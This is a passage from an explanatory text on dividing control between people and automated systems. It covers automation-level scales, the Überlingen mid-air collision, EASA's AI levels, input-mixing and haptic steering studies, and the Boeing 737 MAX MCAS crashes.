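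Fitts's list is still useful for ruling out assignments. Designers should not ask a person to stare at an unchanging screen all night, or ask a program to weigh something it cannot measure. But for every decision they give to the computer, they have to add at least one entry to the list of decisions, covering how somebody will find out that the computer got it wrong.

### Four functions and ten levels

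In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) start, like Dekker and Woods, from the idea that automation changes what people do. Their model, probably the most widely used in the field, divides any task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function can have its own level of automation, on a ten-step scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's work on undersea robots.

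| Level | What the computer does | If the person does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves (**consent**) | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time to object, then acts (**veto**) | The computer acts |
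| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The computer has already acted |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The computer has already acted |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The computer has already acted |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | The computer has already acted |

The step from 5 to 6 is the most important on the scale. At both levels the computer picks one action and the person can stop it. But if the person doesn't respond because they are busy, confused or out of the room, the computer does nothing at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6. The choice between them should therefore depend on whether doing nothing is safe. Waiting for consent is reasonable before a robot cuts bone, because the cut can wait a minute. It worked badly for Spain's shunt reactors, because the grid collapsed before anyone could approve a connection.

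A single automation level for a whole system hides differences between its functions. The collision-avoidance computer in an airliner gathers and analyses data on nearby aircraft without human input, which puts it near the top of the scale for those functions. It then recommends one manoeuvre (level 4), which the pilot flies (level 1). The system could therefore correctly be called either "highly automated" or "advisory".

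Parasuraman and colleagues intended designers to pick a provisional level for each function and then ask how it would affect people's workload, grasp of the situation, skills and tendency to trust the computer too much. Designers would then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would do, and revise the levels if necessary.

That procedure depends on accurate predictions about people. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, agree with a fellow researcher that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and note a "frustrating discrepancy" between the models' predictions and real life. The scale also suits some functions better than others. A veto over gathering information, for example, is hard to define. The levels are therefore more useful as a vocabulary for describing a design than as evidence that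 it will succeed.

### Who proposes, who keeps things moving, who decides

On the ten-level scale, the computer always produces the options from level 2 upwards. No level therefore covers a dispatcher who sketches a route and has a program check it for fuel, or a doctor and a program that each suggest a diagnosis.

Mary Cummings and Sylvain Bruni, in a 2009 handbook chapter on collaborative decision making, replaced the single scale with three roles. The generator produces possible solutions. The moderator keeps the process moving, for example by determining when to stop searching and start choosing. The decider makes the final choice. They rate each role on a five-step scale from entirely human to entirely automatic, with an even split between person and computer in the middle.

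Separating the moderator from the decider is the most useful part, because whoever controls the timing can control the result. Suppose a program shows a dispatcher a proposed route and a 20-second countdown. She is officially the decider, but if she needs a minute to check the route, the computer, as moderator, has in effect made the decision. Letting her pause the countdown would return the decision to her without any other change to the program.

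Cummings and Bruni applied the roles to several displays for planning missile strikes, and the roles distinguished designs that the ten levels would group together. This shows that the roles can describe differences between designs, but not that designers who use the roles build safer systems.

### Whether each party can see, predict and direct the other

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues think the problem is more basic than the choice of scale. They argue in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that function allocation, supervisory control and several newer approaches all use levels of autonomy to decide who does what. Levels describe how much one party does without the other. The researchers want designers to start from interdependence, meaning the ways each party relies on the other to do its own part well.

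Their later work on this approach, which they call coactive design, turns it into three tests:

- **Observability:** can each party see the other's relevant state, including what it knows and what it is trying to do?
- **Predictability:** can each anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them?
- **Directability:** can each influence what the other does next?

Two systems at the same level of automation can get opposite results on these tests. Imagine two level 4 route planners, each of which suggests a single route. One displays the storm boundary it assumed and lets the dispatcher move it, while the other displays only the route. With the second planner, a dispatcher who suspects an error can reject the suggestion but can't find or correct its cause, so the next suggestion will probably contain the same error.

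To apply the tests, the designer goes through the task step by step and asks who could perform each step, how reliably, and whether the other party could help. A step may fail without that help, or the help may only make it faster or more reliable. Slides on the method posted by the National Academies list these optional, "soft" dependencies among the things the method can model. Soft dependencies matter most when something unexpected happens, because they provide other ways to do the job.

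The evidence for coactive design is encouraging but thin. Johnson's team used it to prepare for the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge and won the contest, in which teams operated a simulated humanoid robot over a poor connection. But the team also had very good engineers, and nobody tested the same team with a different method. Analysing every step in both directions also takes far longer than picking a level, so it makes sense to reserve it for decisions where a mistake would be serious.

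### Rerouting flights around a storm

Suppose a line of thunderstorms is moving across the main arrival route to a large airport. An airline dispatcher has 12 flights bound for the airport, a program that can plan routes, and 30 minutes before the first flight has to turn. Cummings regards this sort of planning as well suited to people and computers working together. The rules for building an efficient route are clear, so a program can find one quickly, but it uses only the variables that its designers thought of and could quantify.

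The table assigns every decision twice, once with the dispatcher and the program sharing a map and once with her supervising the program.

| Decision | Function | Shared control | Supervisory control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which weather data to trust | Gathering | The program merges radar and forecasts while the dispatcher adds pilots' reports and marks doubtful readings. | The program merges the data and displays their age. The dispatcher checks it for gaps. |
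| Where the storm blocks the way | Analysing | Both adjust one boundary. The program moves it with each radar update, and she stretches it where pilots report turbulence. | The program draws the boundary, using a safety distance she chose beforehand. |
| What matters most: delay, fuel or connections | Deciding | She changes the priorities as the routes take shape and sees the cost of each change. | She sets the priorities before the program starts. |
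| Which routes to consider | Deciding | She drags a line across the map, and the program bends it away from traffic and fuel limits as she draws. | The program generates the routes. |
| Which route each flight gets | Deciding | The route is the line that both have shaped. | The program selects a route. She can change it or stop it. |
| When to send the route | Acting | She sends it, and the program holds back any route that fails the fuel check. | The program sends it five minutes before the turn unless she objects (level 6). |
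| When to reopen the plan | Analysing | Either can reopen it at any time. | The program replans when the forecast shifts by more than a set amount. She can also order a new plan. |
| Whether to fly the route | Deciding | The captain and air traffic control | The captain and air traffic control |

Combining the program's line with hers is a separate design problem, but time is a more basic limit. If shaping a route together takes three minutes, 12 flights take 36 minutes, and she has 30. Under supervisory control, she might spend four minutes setting priorities and limits, which leaves just over two minutes to check each finished route.

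She can also divide the flights. If nine are simple, she can let the program plan those and spend a minute checking each plan. She can then plan the three difficult ones with the program, at three minutes each. With the four minutes for setting limits, that takes 22 minutes and leaves eight for surprises.

Suppose a new storm cell grows where none was forecast. If she is drawing a route through that area, she will probably notice at once, and she may have information the program lacks, such as that two crews have just asked to turn back. If she is working on a flight 200 kilometres away, shared control is of little help. Under supervisory control, the response depends on whether the program receives the new radar data and treats the change as large enough to replan.

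The three tests show what to build in either case. She needs to see that the last two radar updates never arrived. She needs to be able to predict that the program will send every flight south once the northern gap narrows, since that would crowd the southern route. And she needs to be able to forbid the southern route for one flight without redoing the other 11. The program also needs to receive her reason for rejecting a route. If she can only press "no", it may offer nearly the same one again.

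The last row is the same in both columns because neither the dispatcher nor her program can settle it. Controllers have to clear the route, and the captain can refuse one that looks dangerous. They can talk it over by radio if they have half an hour, but if they have only half a minute, they need to know already who makes the final decision.

### Two opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo jet with two pilots were approaching the same point at 36,000 feet above Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft, and both carried TCAS, an onboard collision-avoidance system. When two aircraft get dangerously close, their TCAS computers coordinate by radio, and one announces a climb to its crew while the other announces a descent. Pilots call this announcement a resolution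 advisory.

The times below, in UTC, come from the German accident investigators, in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller instructs the Tupolev to descend quickly. |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS announces "climb" in the Tupolev, which is starting to descend, and "descend" in the Boeing, whose captain obeys. |
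| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent. The controller does not take it in. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS announces "increase climb" in the Tupolev, which keeps descending. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. All 71 people die. |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. Three seconds after the first advisory, the copilot said that the system was indicating a climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, questioned the descent again without effect.

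The Tupolev's Russian crew did not have a clear rule to follow. The BFU found that the international regulations were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the description of TCAS in the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority. Albright (2012), in *Case study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, notes that pilots under American rules were already supposed to follow TCAS in a conflict. The Russian crew and the American-licensed pilots of the Boeing therefore had different understandings of who had the last word.

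Each party also lacked information that the others had. The controller could not see the advisories on his screen. He missed the Boeing's report because its two pilots transmitted at once and another aircraft called on a second frequency. He told the Tupolev's crew that the traffic was on their right, when it was on their left. The Tupolev's crew could not see the Boeing's advisory, but they could have predicted it, because TCAS gives the two aircraft opposite manoeuvres, so "climb" for one very probably meant "descend" for the other. The BFU remarks that their decision to keep descending took no account of this.

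In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people nearly collided in circumstances that Albright calls nearly identical to those at Überlingen. In October 2002, after the Überlingen accident, the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, require pilots to follow an advisory whatever the controller says before, during or after it. The BFU made an exception for cases in which obeying would endanger the aircraft. ICAO changed its rules accordingly in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, a company's blog post on the accident.

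The new order of precedence puts a computer, TCAS, above the controller and below the pilot. TCAS gets fresher data than a controller's radar display, and only TCAS coordinates both aircraft, though that advantage is lost as soon as one crew does something else. FlightGlobal quotes the BFU as saying that the system's philosophy allows "only one procedure" after an advisory, which is to follow it. However, TCAS lacks some information that controllers have, for instance about aircraft without working transponders, and a crew that always obeys will also obey a faulty advisory. A rule that is right nearly every time is still better than a fresh judgement, because with about 35 seconds between the advisory and the collision, a crew had little chance of working out which source was wrong.

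A clear ranking would not have fixed the other failures that night. The controller was alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched his radar to a reduced mode, and he did not know that this removed the visual conflict warning. The BFU calculated that the warning would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, early enough that TCAS would not have been needed. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger at 21:33:24 and tried to phone Zurich, but the lines were down for maintenance.

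The BFU also asked ICAO to develop a way to send advisories to controllers automatically. This would give controllers the information they had lacked, which the rule change did not do because it dealt only with authority. An organisation that gives one party the final decision should also make sure that everyone else finds out when that party has made it.

### When the computer may overrule the person

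A TCAS advisory takes precedence over an air traffic controller's instruction, but a pilot still has to follow it by hand, except on some newer Airbus aircraft whose autopilot can do so. Automatic emergency braking both decides to brake and applies the brakes itself.

The main reason to let the computer brake without the driver's consent is lack of time. Cummings puts the lag between a person's decision and the muscles' response at about half a second. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about seven metres in that time, and it travels farther while the driver is noticing the danger. Waiting for consent or allowing time for a veto would defeat the purpose. The computer's power is also narrow, since it can only brake, and does so only when a crash seems imminent. A wrong stop is usually less harmful than the crash it was meant to prevent, although it can cause a rear-end collision. The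 computer's authority is not quite final, because international rules for these systems require that the driver be able to interrupt the braking.

Those conditions were missing in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down repeatedly based on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on both flights, and neither crew regained control. The pilots had the right to overrule the software and switches that would have cut its power, but they had very little final authority in practice, because they had to diagnose the fault among several simultaneous warnings while the software kept pushing the nose down.

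Before giving a computer the last word, a designer should be able to explain why no person could act in time, what the computer will do if a sensor fails, how much harm a mistaken action could cause and how the person can interrupt it. The sensor question matters for braking systems, given Cummings's warning about radar and cameras in heavy rain. When the sensors work poorly, the system should do less, and the driver should know this.

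### The European aviation regulator's levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own scheme for classifying artificial intelligence in aviation, based mainly on authority. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) lists four levels, from 0 to 3. The finer divisions below come from EASA's March 2024 concept paper.

| Level | Who decides | Who acts | When the person can step in | Example |
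|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system has no link to decisions. It gathers and analyses data in the background. | – | – | – |
| 1A | The person, with better information | The person | Always in charge | Software that organises or predicts data for the pilot |
| 1B | The person, choosing among options from the system | The person | Always in charge | Accepting or correcting a suggested radio frequency |
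| 2A | The person, or the system under the person's direction | The system | At any time | An automatic landing that the pilot can abandon |
| 2B | Both, and they can redivide the work as they go | Both | At any time | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | The system | The system | Only when safety requires it | An operator who ends one drone's flight after an alert |
| 3B | The system | The system | Never, since no person is involved | – |

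Level 3, the newest part, covers operations in which the person is remote or absent. EASA postponed it in 2024 and took it up in a third version of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released as a proposal in June, with comments due by 12 August. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the proposal, describes two substitutes for having a person present. In remote oversight, someone intervenes when the system raises an alert, which works only if the system detects the problem. In delegated oversight, a separate system does the monitoring. Both are meant to satisfy the human oversight requirement in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

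The level alone does not determine how much proof a manufacturer needs. Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as treating the safety impact as a further criterion. Under the 2024 paper, EASA would at first accept no machine learning, at any level, in the components whose failure would do the most harm. Its 2026 paper adds that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations.

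EASA's scheme is easier to apply than the ten levels, but its Level 2A does not distinguish consent from veto. It covers both an assistant that configures the aircraft for landing after the pilot has decided to land and a system that decides to land unless the pilot objects. If the pilot is distracted for ten seconds, the first system waits and the second goes ahead. Anyone who uses the scheme should therefore record, next to the level, what the system does when the person doesn't respond.

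The levels also leave out whether a person is obliged to follow the computer's instruction. TCAS follows fixed rules and so falls outside the scheme, but a machine-learning version that announced a manoeuvre for the pilot to fly would probably count as level 1B, support for a human decision. Yet since 2003 pilots have had to fly the manoeuvre TCAS announces, with almost no discretion.

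## Setting up shared control

In shared control, the person and the computer both send commands to the machine, unlike over Überlingen, where the Tupolev's crew received two opposite orders and could follow only one. A designer therefore has to decide how to combine the commands. With input mixing, software combines them. With haptic shared control, the person and a computer-controlled motor push on the same steering wheel or stick, and its position becomes the command.

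### Mixing two commands into one

The simplest form of input mixing is a weighted average:

u = αh + (1 − α)c

Here h is the person's command, c is the computer's, u is the command that the machine receives, and α is the person's share, from 0 (the computer alone) to 1 (the person alone). Suppose a driver steers 4° to the right, the computer's command is 2° to the right, and α is 0.75. The car receives 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5°. The software repeats this calculation many times a second.

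The symbol stands for the human's share of control in some papers and the machine's in others. Here it means the human's share, as it does in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, a review of shared driving by Wang, Na and colleagues (2020). It means the machine's share in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control* by Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015). An engineer who copies a rule from one convention to the other without checking will give control to the wrong party.

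The weight also determines whether the person has final authority. Suppose the driver and the computer can each command up to 10° in either direction, α is 0.3, and a faulty computer commands 10° to the right. If the driver steers as far left as she can, the car receives 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 10 = 4° to the right, so she can't overrule the computer even if she is allowed to. With equal ranges, she can turn the car left when the computer commands a full right turn only if α exceeds 0.5. Otherwise she needs a way to raise α, such as a button or a rule that increases it when she steers hard.

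Input mixing can also leave the person unsure what the computer is doing. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) discusses an aircraft control stick that works this way. If the pilot keeps the stick centred, the computer's full command goes to the aircraft, and the pilot can add to it by moving the stick. Abbink, Mulder and Boer argue that pilots will find it hard to know when and how to disagree with the computer, because its contribution is unclear. The same stick movement also produces different results at different moments, which probably weakens the pilot's sense of how the aircraft handles, and the pilot would need that sense most if the computer failed.

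Mixing is still useful when the person can't push against anything. Some assistive robots read the electrical activity of muscles or the brain, and these signals are often too coarse for a person to complete a task with them alone. Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 robotics papers and found that 32 used mixing, which they call input blending.

### Setting α from confidence, intent or risk

A fixed α is simple, but it gives the computer the same influence whether or not it is reliable. Owan and colleagues tied α to the chance that the computer would fail. Their robot arm had to put a peg into a hole, a stand-in for drilling aircraft parts. The computer had a planned path to where the hole should be, but the hole could be somewhere else. An operator guided the arm with a handle and could see the hole through a camera.

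They set the person's share equal to the probability of failure. If the error in the hole's position follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the tip of the arm is a distance d from the expected surface, then

α = ½[1 − erf(d / (σ√2))]

where erf is the error function, a standard function in statistics. The person's share is about 2% at two standard deviations from the surface, 16% at one, and 50% at the surface itself. The robot therefore makes most of the approach, and the person gains influence where the camera view becomes useful.

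Owan and colleagues report that this arrangement tolerated more than five times as much position error as the robot did alone. That comparison doesn't show how much the robot helped the operator. They also found chattering, in which control switched rapidly between the operator and the robot when their commands were far apart near the goal. Smoothing the changes in α over about 0.08 seconds stopped it.

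The extension to several kinds of failure needs correcting before anyone reuses it. It sets the machine's share of control to 1 minus the product of the failure probabilities. With two independent failures, each with a 50% chance, the machine gets 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the control, but its chance of avoiding both failures is only 25%. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each failure would instead give the machine a 25% share.

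Other systems set the weight from the person's inferred intent, and they often change it in the opposite direction. Suppose a person uses a joystick to move a robot arm towards two cups, and the program starts by giving each cup a 50% probability of being the one she wants. If a movement to the left is three times as likely when she wants the left cup as when she wants the right one, a single movement to the left raises the left cup's probability to 75%. A second, independent movement to the left raises it to 90%. The program then adds more of its own motion towards the left cup. In a common version, the program's share rises as the arm gets closer to the cup.

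The peg robot gives the machine less control near the goal, while the cup robot gives it more. Both rules use "confidence", but Owan and colleagues mean confidence that the machine can do the job, while the cup robot's rule uses confidence about what the person wants. A system needs both, because a robot can have full confidence that the person wants the left cup and still be likely to knock it over.

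Risk is a third basis for dividing control. Wang and colleagues describe a rule with three zones. The person has full control while her command is safe, the computer takes over when it is dangerous, and the software blends the two in between. *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?* describes a steering correction away from oncoming cars that is proportional to an indicator of driving risk. These rules depend on the computer judging danger correctly, and if it misreads the road, it will take control for the wrong reason.

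Designers can also adjust the amount of help to the driver's condition, and some systems give more when a driver is doing very little or has too much to do. Wang, Suga and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Fixed and sEMG-Based Adaptive Shared Steering Control*, tested guidance that adapts to activity in the driver's forearm muscles, using 18 attentive or distracted drivers. Muscle activity is easy to measure but ambiguous, since a driver may grip the wheel because she disagrees with the computer or because she is frightened.

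### When the average is the worst choice

Suppose a fallen branch lies in the middle of the road, with room to pass on either side. The driver steers 3° left and the computer commands 3° right. With equal weights, the car receives

0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 3 = 0

and drives straight into the branch, although both commands were safe. Giving the driver 70% produces only 1.2° to the left, which may still not be enough. To get the 3° she wants at equal weights, she would have to steer 9° left, and she has no way of knowing that unless she can tell what the computer is doing. If the computer responds to her larger movement by steering further right, even 9° won't be enough.

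Averaging the commands causes the error. Software can avoid it by averaging the parties' scores for each option instead. The scores below are invented, and 10 is the best.

| Option | Driver's score | Computer's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Straight ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass on the right | 4 | 10 | 7 |

The car passes on the left. Straight ahead can never be chosen, because neither party gives it any points. In practice, a driver with a second to spare can't fill in scores, so the software has to infer them from how she steers. The top two averages are close enough that a small change in the sensor readings could change the choice halfway through the manoeuvre, so the software has to commit to one side unless the driver clearly changes her mind.

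Another solution is to use one party's command and drop the other's. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Cimolino and Graham (2022) classified 55 systems, listing 42 that combine commands and 13 that select one. Some powered wheelchairs follow the user's joystick until the software judges that the user has made a mistake, and then follow the software's command instead. Selection avoids the branch, but it gives one party complete control for a moment, so it matters a great deal who selects.

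### Guiding through force

Haptic shared control lets the person feel the disagreement. In its simplest form, the motor behaves like a spring that pulls the steering wheel towards the computer's preferred angle:

τ = K(θc − θ)

Here θ is the wheel's current angle, θc is the angle the computer has calculated, and τ is the guiding torque. K is the stiffness, the torque per degree of difference between the two angles. If K is 0.5 newton metres per degree and the wheel is 2° from the computer's angle, the driver feels a torque of 1 newton metre.

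At the branch, the computer's angle is 3° right and the driver holds the wheel at 3° left, so they are 6° apart. The motor applies a torque of 0.5 × 6 = 3 newton metres. If her hands are 20 centimetres from the centre of the wheel, she has to resist a force of 3 / 0.2 = 15 newtons, about the weight of a 1.5-kilogram bag. If K is 2 instead of 0.5, she has to resist 60 newtons, about the weight of a 6-kilogram bag, while trying to avoid an accident.

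Haptic control can also end up splitting the difference. Suppose the driver's arms act as a second spring, with stiffness Kh, pulling towards her own angle θh. If no other forces act on the wheel, it settles where the two torques cancel:

θ = (Khθh + Kθc) / (Kh + K)

This is the mixing formula again, with α = Kh / (Kh + K). If both springs are equally stiff, the wheel settles at zero and the car again heads for the branch. But with haptic control, the driver feels the motor pulling against her and can raise α, her share of control, by tensing her arms, whereas with input mixing the software sets α.

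The driver can also reduce her share of control to almost nothing by relaxing. Her hands are still on the wheel, but she is now supervising the steering, and a hands-on-wheel sensor can't detect the difference.

Choosing K is a compromise, because a stiffer spring corrects errors better when the computer is right but is harder to overrule. Abbink and colleagues found that none of the user studies with fixed forces explained their choice of force, and trial and error seems to have been the usual method. The group suggests keeping the force below the maximum that people can exert. It is safer to set the limit for the weakest likely driver with one hand on the wheel, and to cap the torque at that limit however wrong θc is.

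Stiffness can also vary. In the peg experiment, the handle's stiffness ranged from 10 newtons per metre when the program's confidence was low to 75 when it was high. One centimetre from the planned path, the operator felt a pull of 0.1 newtons at low confidence and 0.75 at high confidence. A weak pull was therefore a sign to the operator that the plan might be wrong.

### The design axioms

Abbink and colleagues accompanied their 2018 definition of shared control with design rules, which they call axioms. The first is that shared control should combine the efforts of both parties so that each directly perceives how the other is shaping its intent, "without having to wait for controlled system dynamics to reveal the outcome". For example, a driver should feel the computer's correction in the steering wheel before she sees the car drift. Input mixing meets this rule only if the designer adds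 a force or a display that conveys the computer's contribution.

They add that designers should reduce conflict by modelling the computer's behaviour on human behaviour. When a conflict arises, the person must have the time and ability to influence what the computer does. Copying human behaviour makes sense for small matters of style, such as how closely a car follows the inside of a bend. It makes less sense when the human habit is dangerous, because the computer may copy a mistake it should correct.

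Under the second axiom, shared control is most useful for safety when conditions can suddenly move outside the computer's operating limits and the person must quickly become more involved. It is most useful for performance when human ability is the main limit and the computer supplies what the person lacks, such as a steady hand in surgery. Designers should therefore state the operating limits explicitly and use them to shape what the person feels or sees. For example, a steering wheel's guidance could fade gradually as the lane markings become harder to read.

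The axioms are design principles, not experimental findings. Abbink and colleagues admit that, when they wrote, the field lacked solid evidence that sharing control has advantages over trading it, partly because researchers, themselves included, had mostly tested their systems in a self-confirming way.

### Sharing a decision

Forces and averages work for sharing control over a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle. But a hospital often has to choose between separate plans, such as admitting a patient or sending her home, which can't be averaged. The first axiom still applies, but the parties have to see each other's influence on a screen.

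A nurse and a program might work together to assign hospital beds for the night. The program proposes ward 3 for a confused elderly patient because it has a free bed. The nurse proposes ward 5 because it has an extra member of staff on duty. The screen shows that her choice would take the bed the program had reserved for a patient coming out of surgery. She marks the need for extra staff as essential, and the program finds an option neither had proposed, which is to move a stable patient from ward 5 to ward 3 and give the confused patient the freed bed.

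To set this up, the designer has to do four things:

1. Let both parties propose, and record the nurse's proposal before showing her the program's, so that she doesn't simply adopt it.
2. Show what each change does to the rest of the plan, including who loses a bed.
3. Let the nurse change the program's assumptions as well as its answer.
4. Set a time when the plan takes effect, late enough for her to object, and state what happens if the two still disagree.

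A nurse who can only accept or reject a finished plan is receiving advice, not sharing the decision. Sharing takes longer, so it makes sense to keep it for difficult cases.

### Driving with and without guidance

Most of the experimental evidence on haptic sharing comes from steering. In Griffiths and Gillespie's early study, *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, a motorised steering wheel improved lane following by at least 30% and reduced visual demand on drivers by about 29%, according to Abbink, Mulder and Boer's summary.

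*Sharing control with haptics* (Mulder, Abbink and Boer, 2012) compared guided and manual steering through curves in a simulator, with 42 drivers of varying age and experience. With guidance, the drivers' largest deviation from the path fell by 11%, and they reversed the wheel 16% less often. The computer steering alone reduced the largest deviation by 35%, so accuracy on an easy road would be little reason to keep the driver involved. The reason to share control is that the driver can catch the computer's errors, but the experiment didn't include such errors and so couldn't test this.

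*Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* (Melman, de Winter and Abbink, 2017) built on an earlier experiment at Delft University of Technology that did include a failure. In that experiment, 32 drivers travelled at a fixed 100 kilometres an hour, with and without guidance. On average, they were 23 centimetres from the centre of the lane when steering manually, 16 with continuous guidance, and 14 with guidance of twice the force.

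The guidance then shut down just before a bend. Manual drivers' largest deviation from the centre averaged 46 centimetres, compared with 56 for drivers who had been using normal guidance and 68 for those using the strong version. Only the drivers who had used the strong version did clearly worse than manual drivers. The effect was brief, and even they had several seconds before they would have left the lane.

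Some drivers fought the strong guidance, while others almost let go of the wheel. A driver who let go completely would still have stayed closer to the centre than the average manual driver, so there was little to discourage drivers from letting go. Increasing the force can therefore turn shared control into supervisory control without anyone deciding to make that change.

In these experiments, the computer controlled the speed, but Melman and colleagues let 24 drivers choose their own. Each drove a 1.8-metre-wide car for 13.9 kilometres along a 2.2-metre-wide lane with cones on both sides, and was told to drive normally and hit as few cones as possible. Everyone drove once manually and once with each of three kinds of guidance: one that was continuous, one that was continuous up to 125 kilometres an hour and faded out by 130, and one that acted only when the car was about to leave the lane.

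| | Manual | Continuous | Fading at high speed | Only near the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (km/h) | 105.7 | 113.3 | 106.4 | 108.3 |
| Time outside the lane | 7.2% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Self-rated workload (out of 100) | 47.8 | 32.8 | 33.3 | 42.2 |

All three kinds of guidance roughly halved the time drivers spent outside the lane, but drivers with continuous guidance also drove over 7 kilometres an hour faster than they did manually, which gives a car about 15% more energy in a crash. The other two designs produced no statistically significant increase in speed.

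With the fading design, 14 of the 24 drivers never reached 125 kilometres an hour, so the guidance never faded for them during the test. They had felt it disappear during practice, though, and knowing that it would do so again seems to have been enough to keep their speed down.

Melman and colleagues conclude that speeding reduces the safety benefit of guidance, but drivers with continuous guidance still had more time before leaving the lane than when they steered manually. The road was unusual, with no traffic and an extremely narrow lane. An earlier simulator study by other researchers found no increase in speed, but it compared two separate groups and may not have been sensitive enough to detect one.

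These tests are short, like most in the field. In Hagenow and colleagues' review, the studies with more than two participants had a median of ten, and most experiments lasted less than an hour. Such tests provide little evidence of how a driver behaves after a year with the same car.

### Conflict, silence and lost practice

Drivers sometimes complain that they are fighting the wheel, often because the computer aims for the centre of the lane while they prefer the inside of a bend. Both paths are acceptable, but the driver has to resist help she doesn't need. If this happens every day, she may learn to ignore the force on the wheel, even when it is pushing her away from a cyclist. A designer can adapt the target path to the driver or leave a zone in the middle of the lane where the motor applies no force.

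That quiet zone also means that the driver may not know whether the guidance is working. In the Delft experiment with the shutdown, drivers with continuous guidance usually noticed when it stopped. Most of those whose guidance acted only outside a half-metre band did not, since they had rarely been far enough from the centre to feel it. As with the silence in FirstEnergy's control room, the absence of guidance didn't show whether the system was working. A status light that doesn't depend on the same software would help.

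Drivers may also not know what happens when they intervene, because some systems switch off when the driver turns the wheel and others stay on. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* (Nakade, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) presents a steering design that lets the driver intervene without deactivating the automation. This avoids an abrupt loss of support, but a driver who expects the automation to switch off may be surprised when it starts pulling on the wheel again.

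People may also misjudge how much they are doing themselves. Cimolino and Graham describe a forearm device that uses electrical pulses to close the user's hand so that she can catch a falling ruler. It is designed to wait a moment so that she feels she made the catch herself. This mistake is harmless in a game, but a surgeon or a pilot needs to know which part of a movement came from the computer.

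Constant guidance may also weaken learning. A new driver has to learn how much the car turns for a given movement of the wheel, and a motor that keeps correcting her steering hides that relationship. Feedback that appears only after an error seems less harmful. In one experiment, some drivers trained with a seat that vibrated when they strayed more than half a metre. When they later drove without the vibrations, they kept their lane better than drivers who had trained without feedback. There is much less evidence on whether guidance erodes existing skill, because it is hard to have one group of drivers use guidance for years while another avoids it.

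### MCAS and the 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are an extreme example of a person and a computer working against each other. The angle of the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, pushes the nose up or down. Pilots could change this angle with switches on the control column, and the MCAS software could change it too. Pulling or pushing the column itself moved the elevators, smaller surfaces hinged to the back of the stabiliser.

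Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle as regulators required when its nose was unusually high. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor that MCAS relied on read about 21° too high, according to the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT. In response, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. The captain used switches to interrupt it and bring the nose back up, but MCAS could start again five seconds after he released them. This happened more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much he had been correcting. The first officer made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

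The pilots had no good way to tell what was moving the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back, a pilot's natural reaction, stopped automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Boeing disabled that function while MCAS was active because it would have prevented MCAS from working. The pilots had some signs, including a wheel beside their knees that turned whenever the stabiliser moved, but another automatic system also turned that wheel on ordinary flights.

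The day before, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. This shows that pilots could overcome MCAS, but not that they could do so reliably. In March 2019, after Boeing had published instructions, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also switched off the motor, but they were flying too fast to turn the stabiliser by hand. The flight data indicate that they restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. American and French investigators objected that their report gave too little weight to the crew's actions, such as leaving the engines at high thrust.

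MCAS falls outside the strict definition of shared control because it could not fly the climb alone. It performed one narrow function regardless of what the pilots were trying to do, and it shared no task with them. However, pilots could fly the 737 MAX without MCAS, unlike the unstable military aircraft that de Winter and colleagues exclude from shared control.

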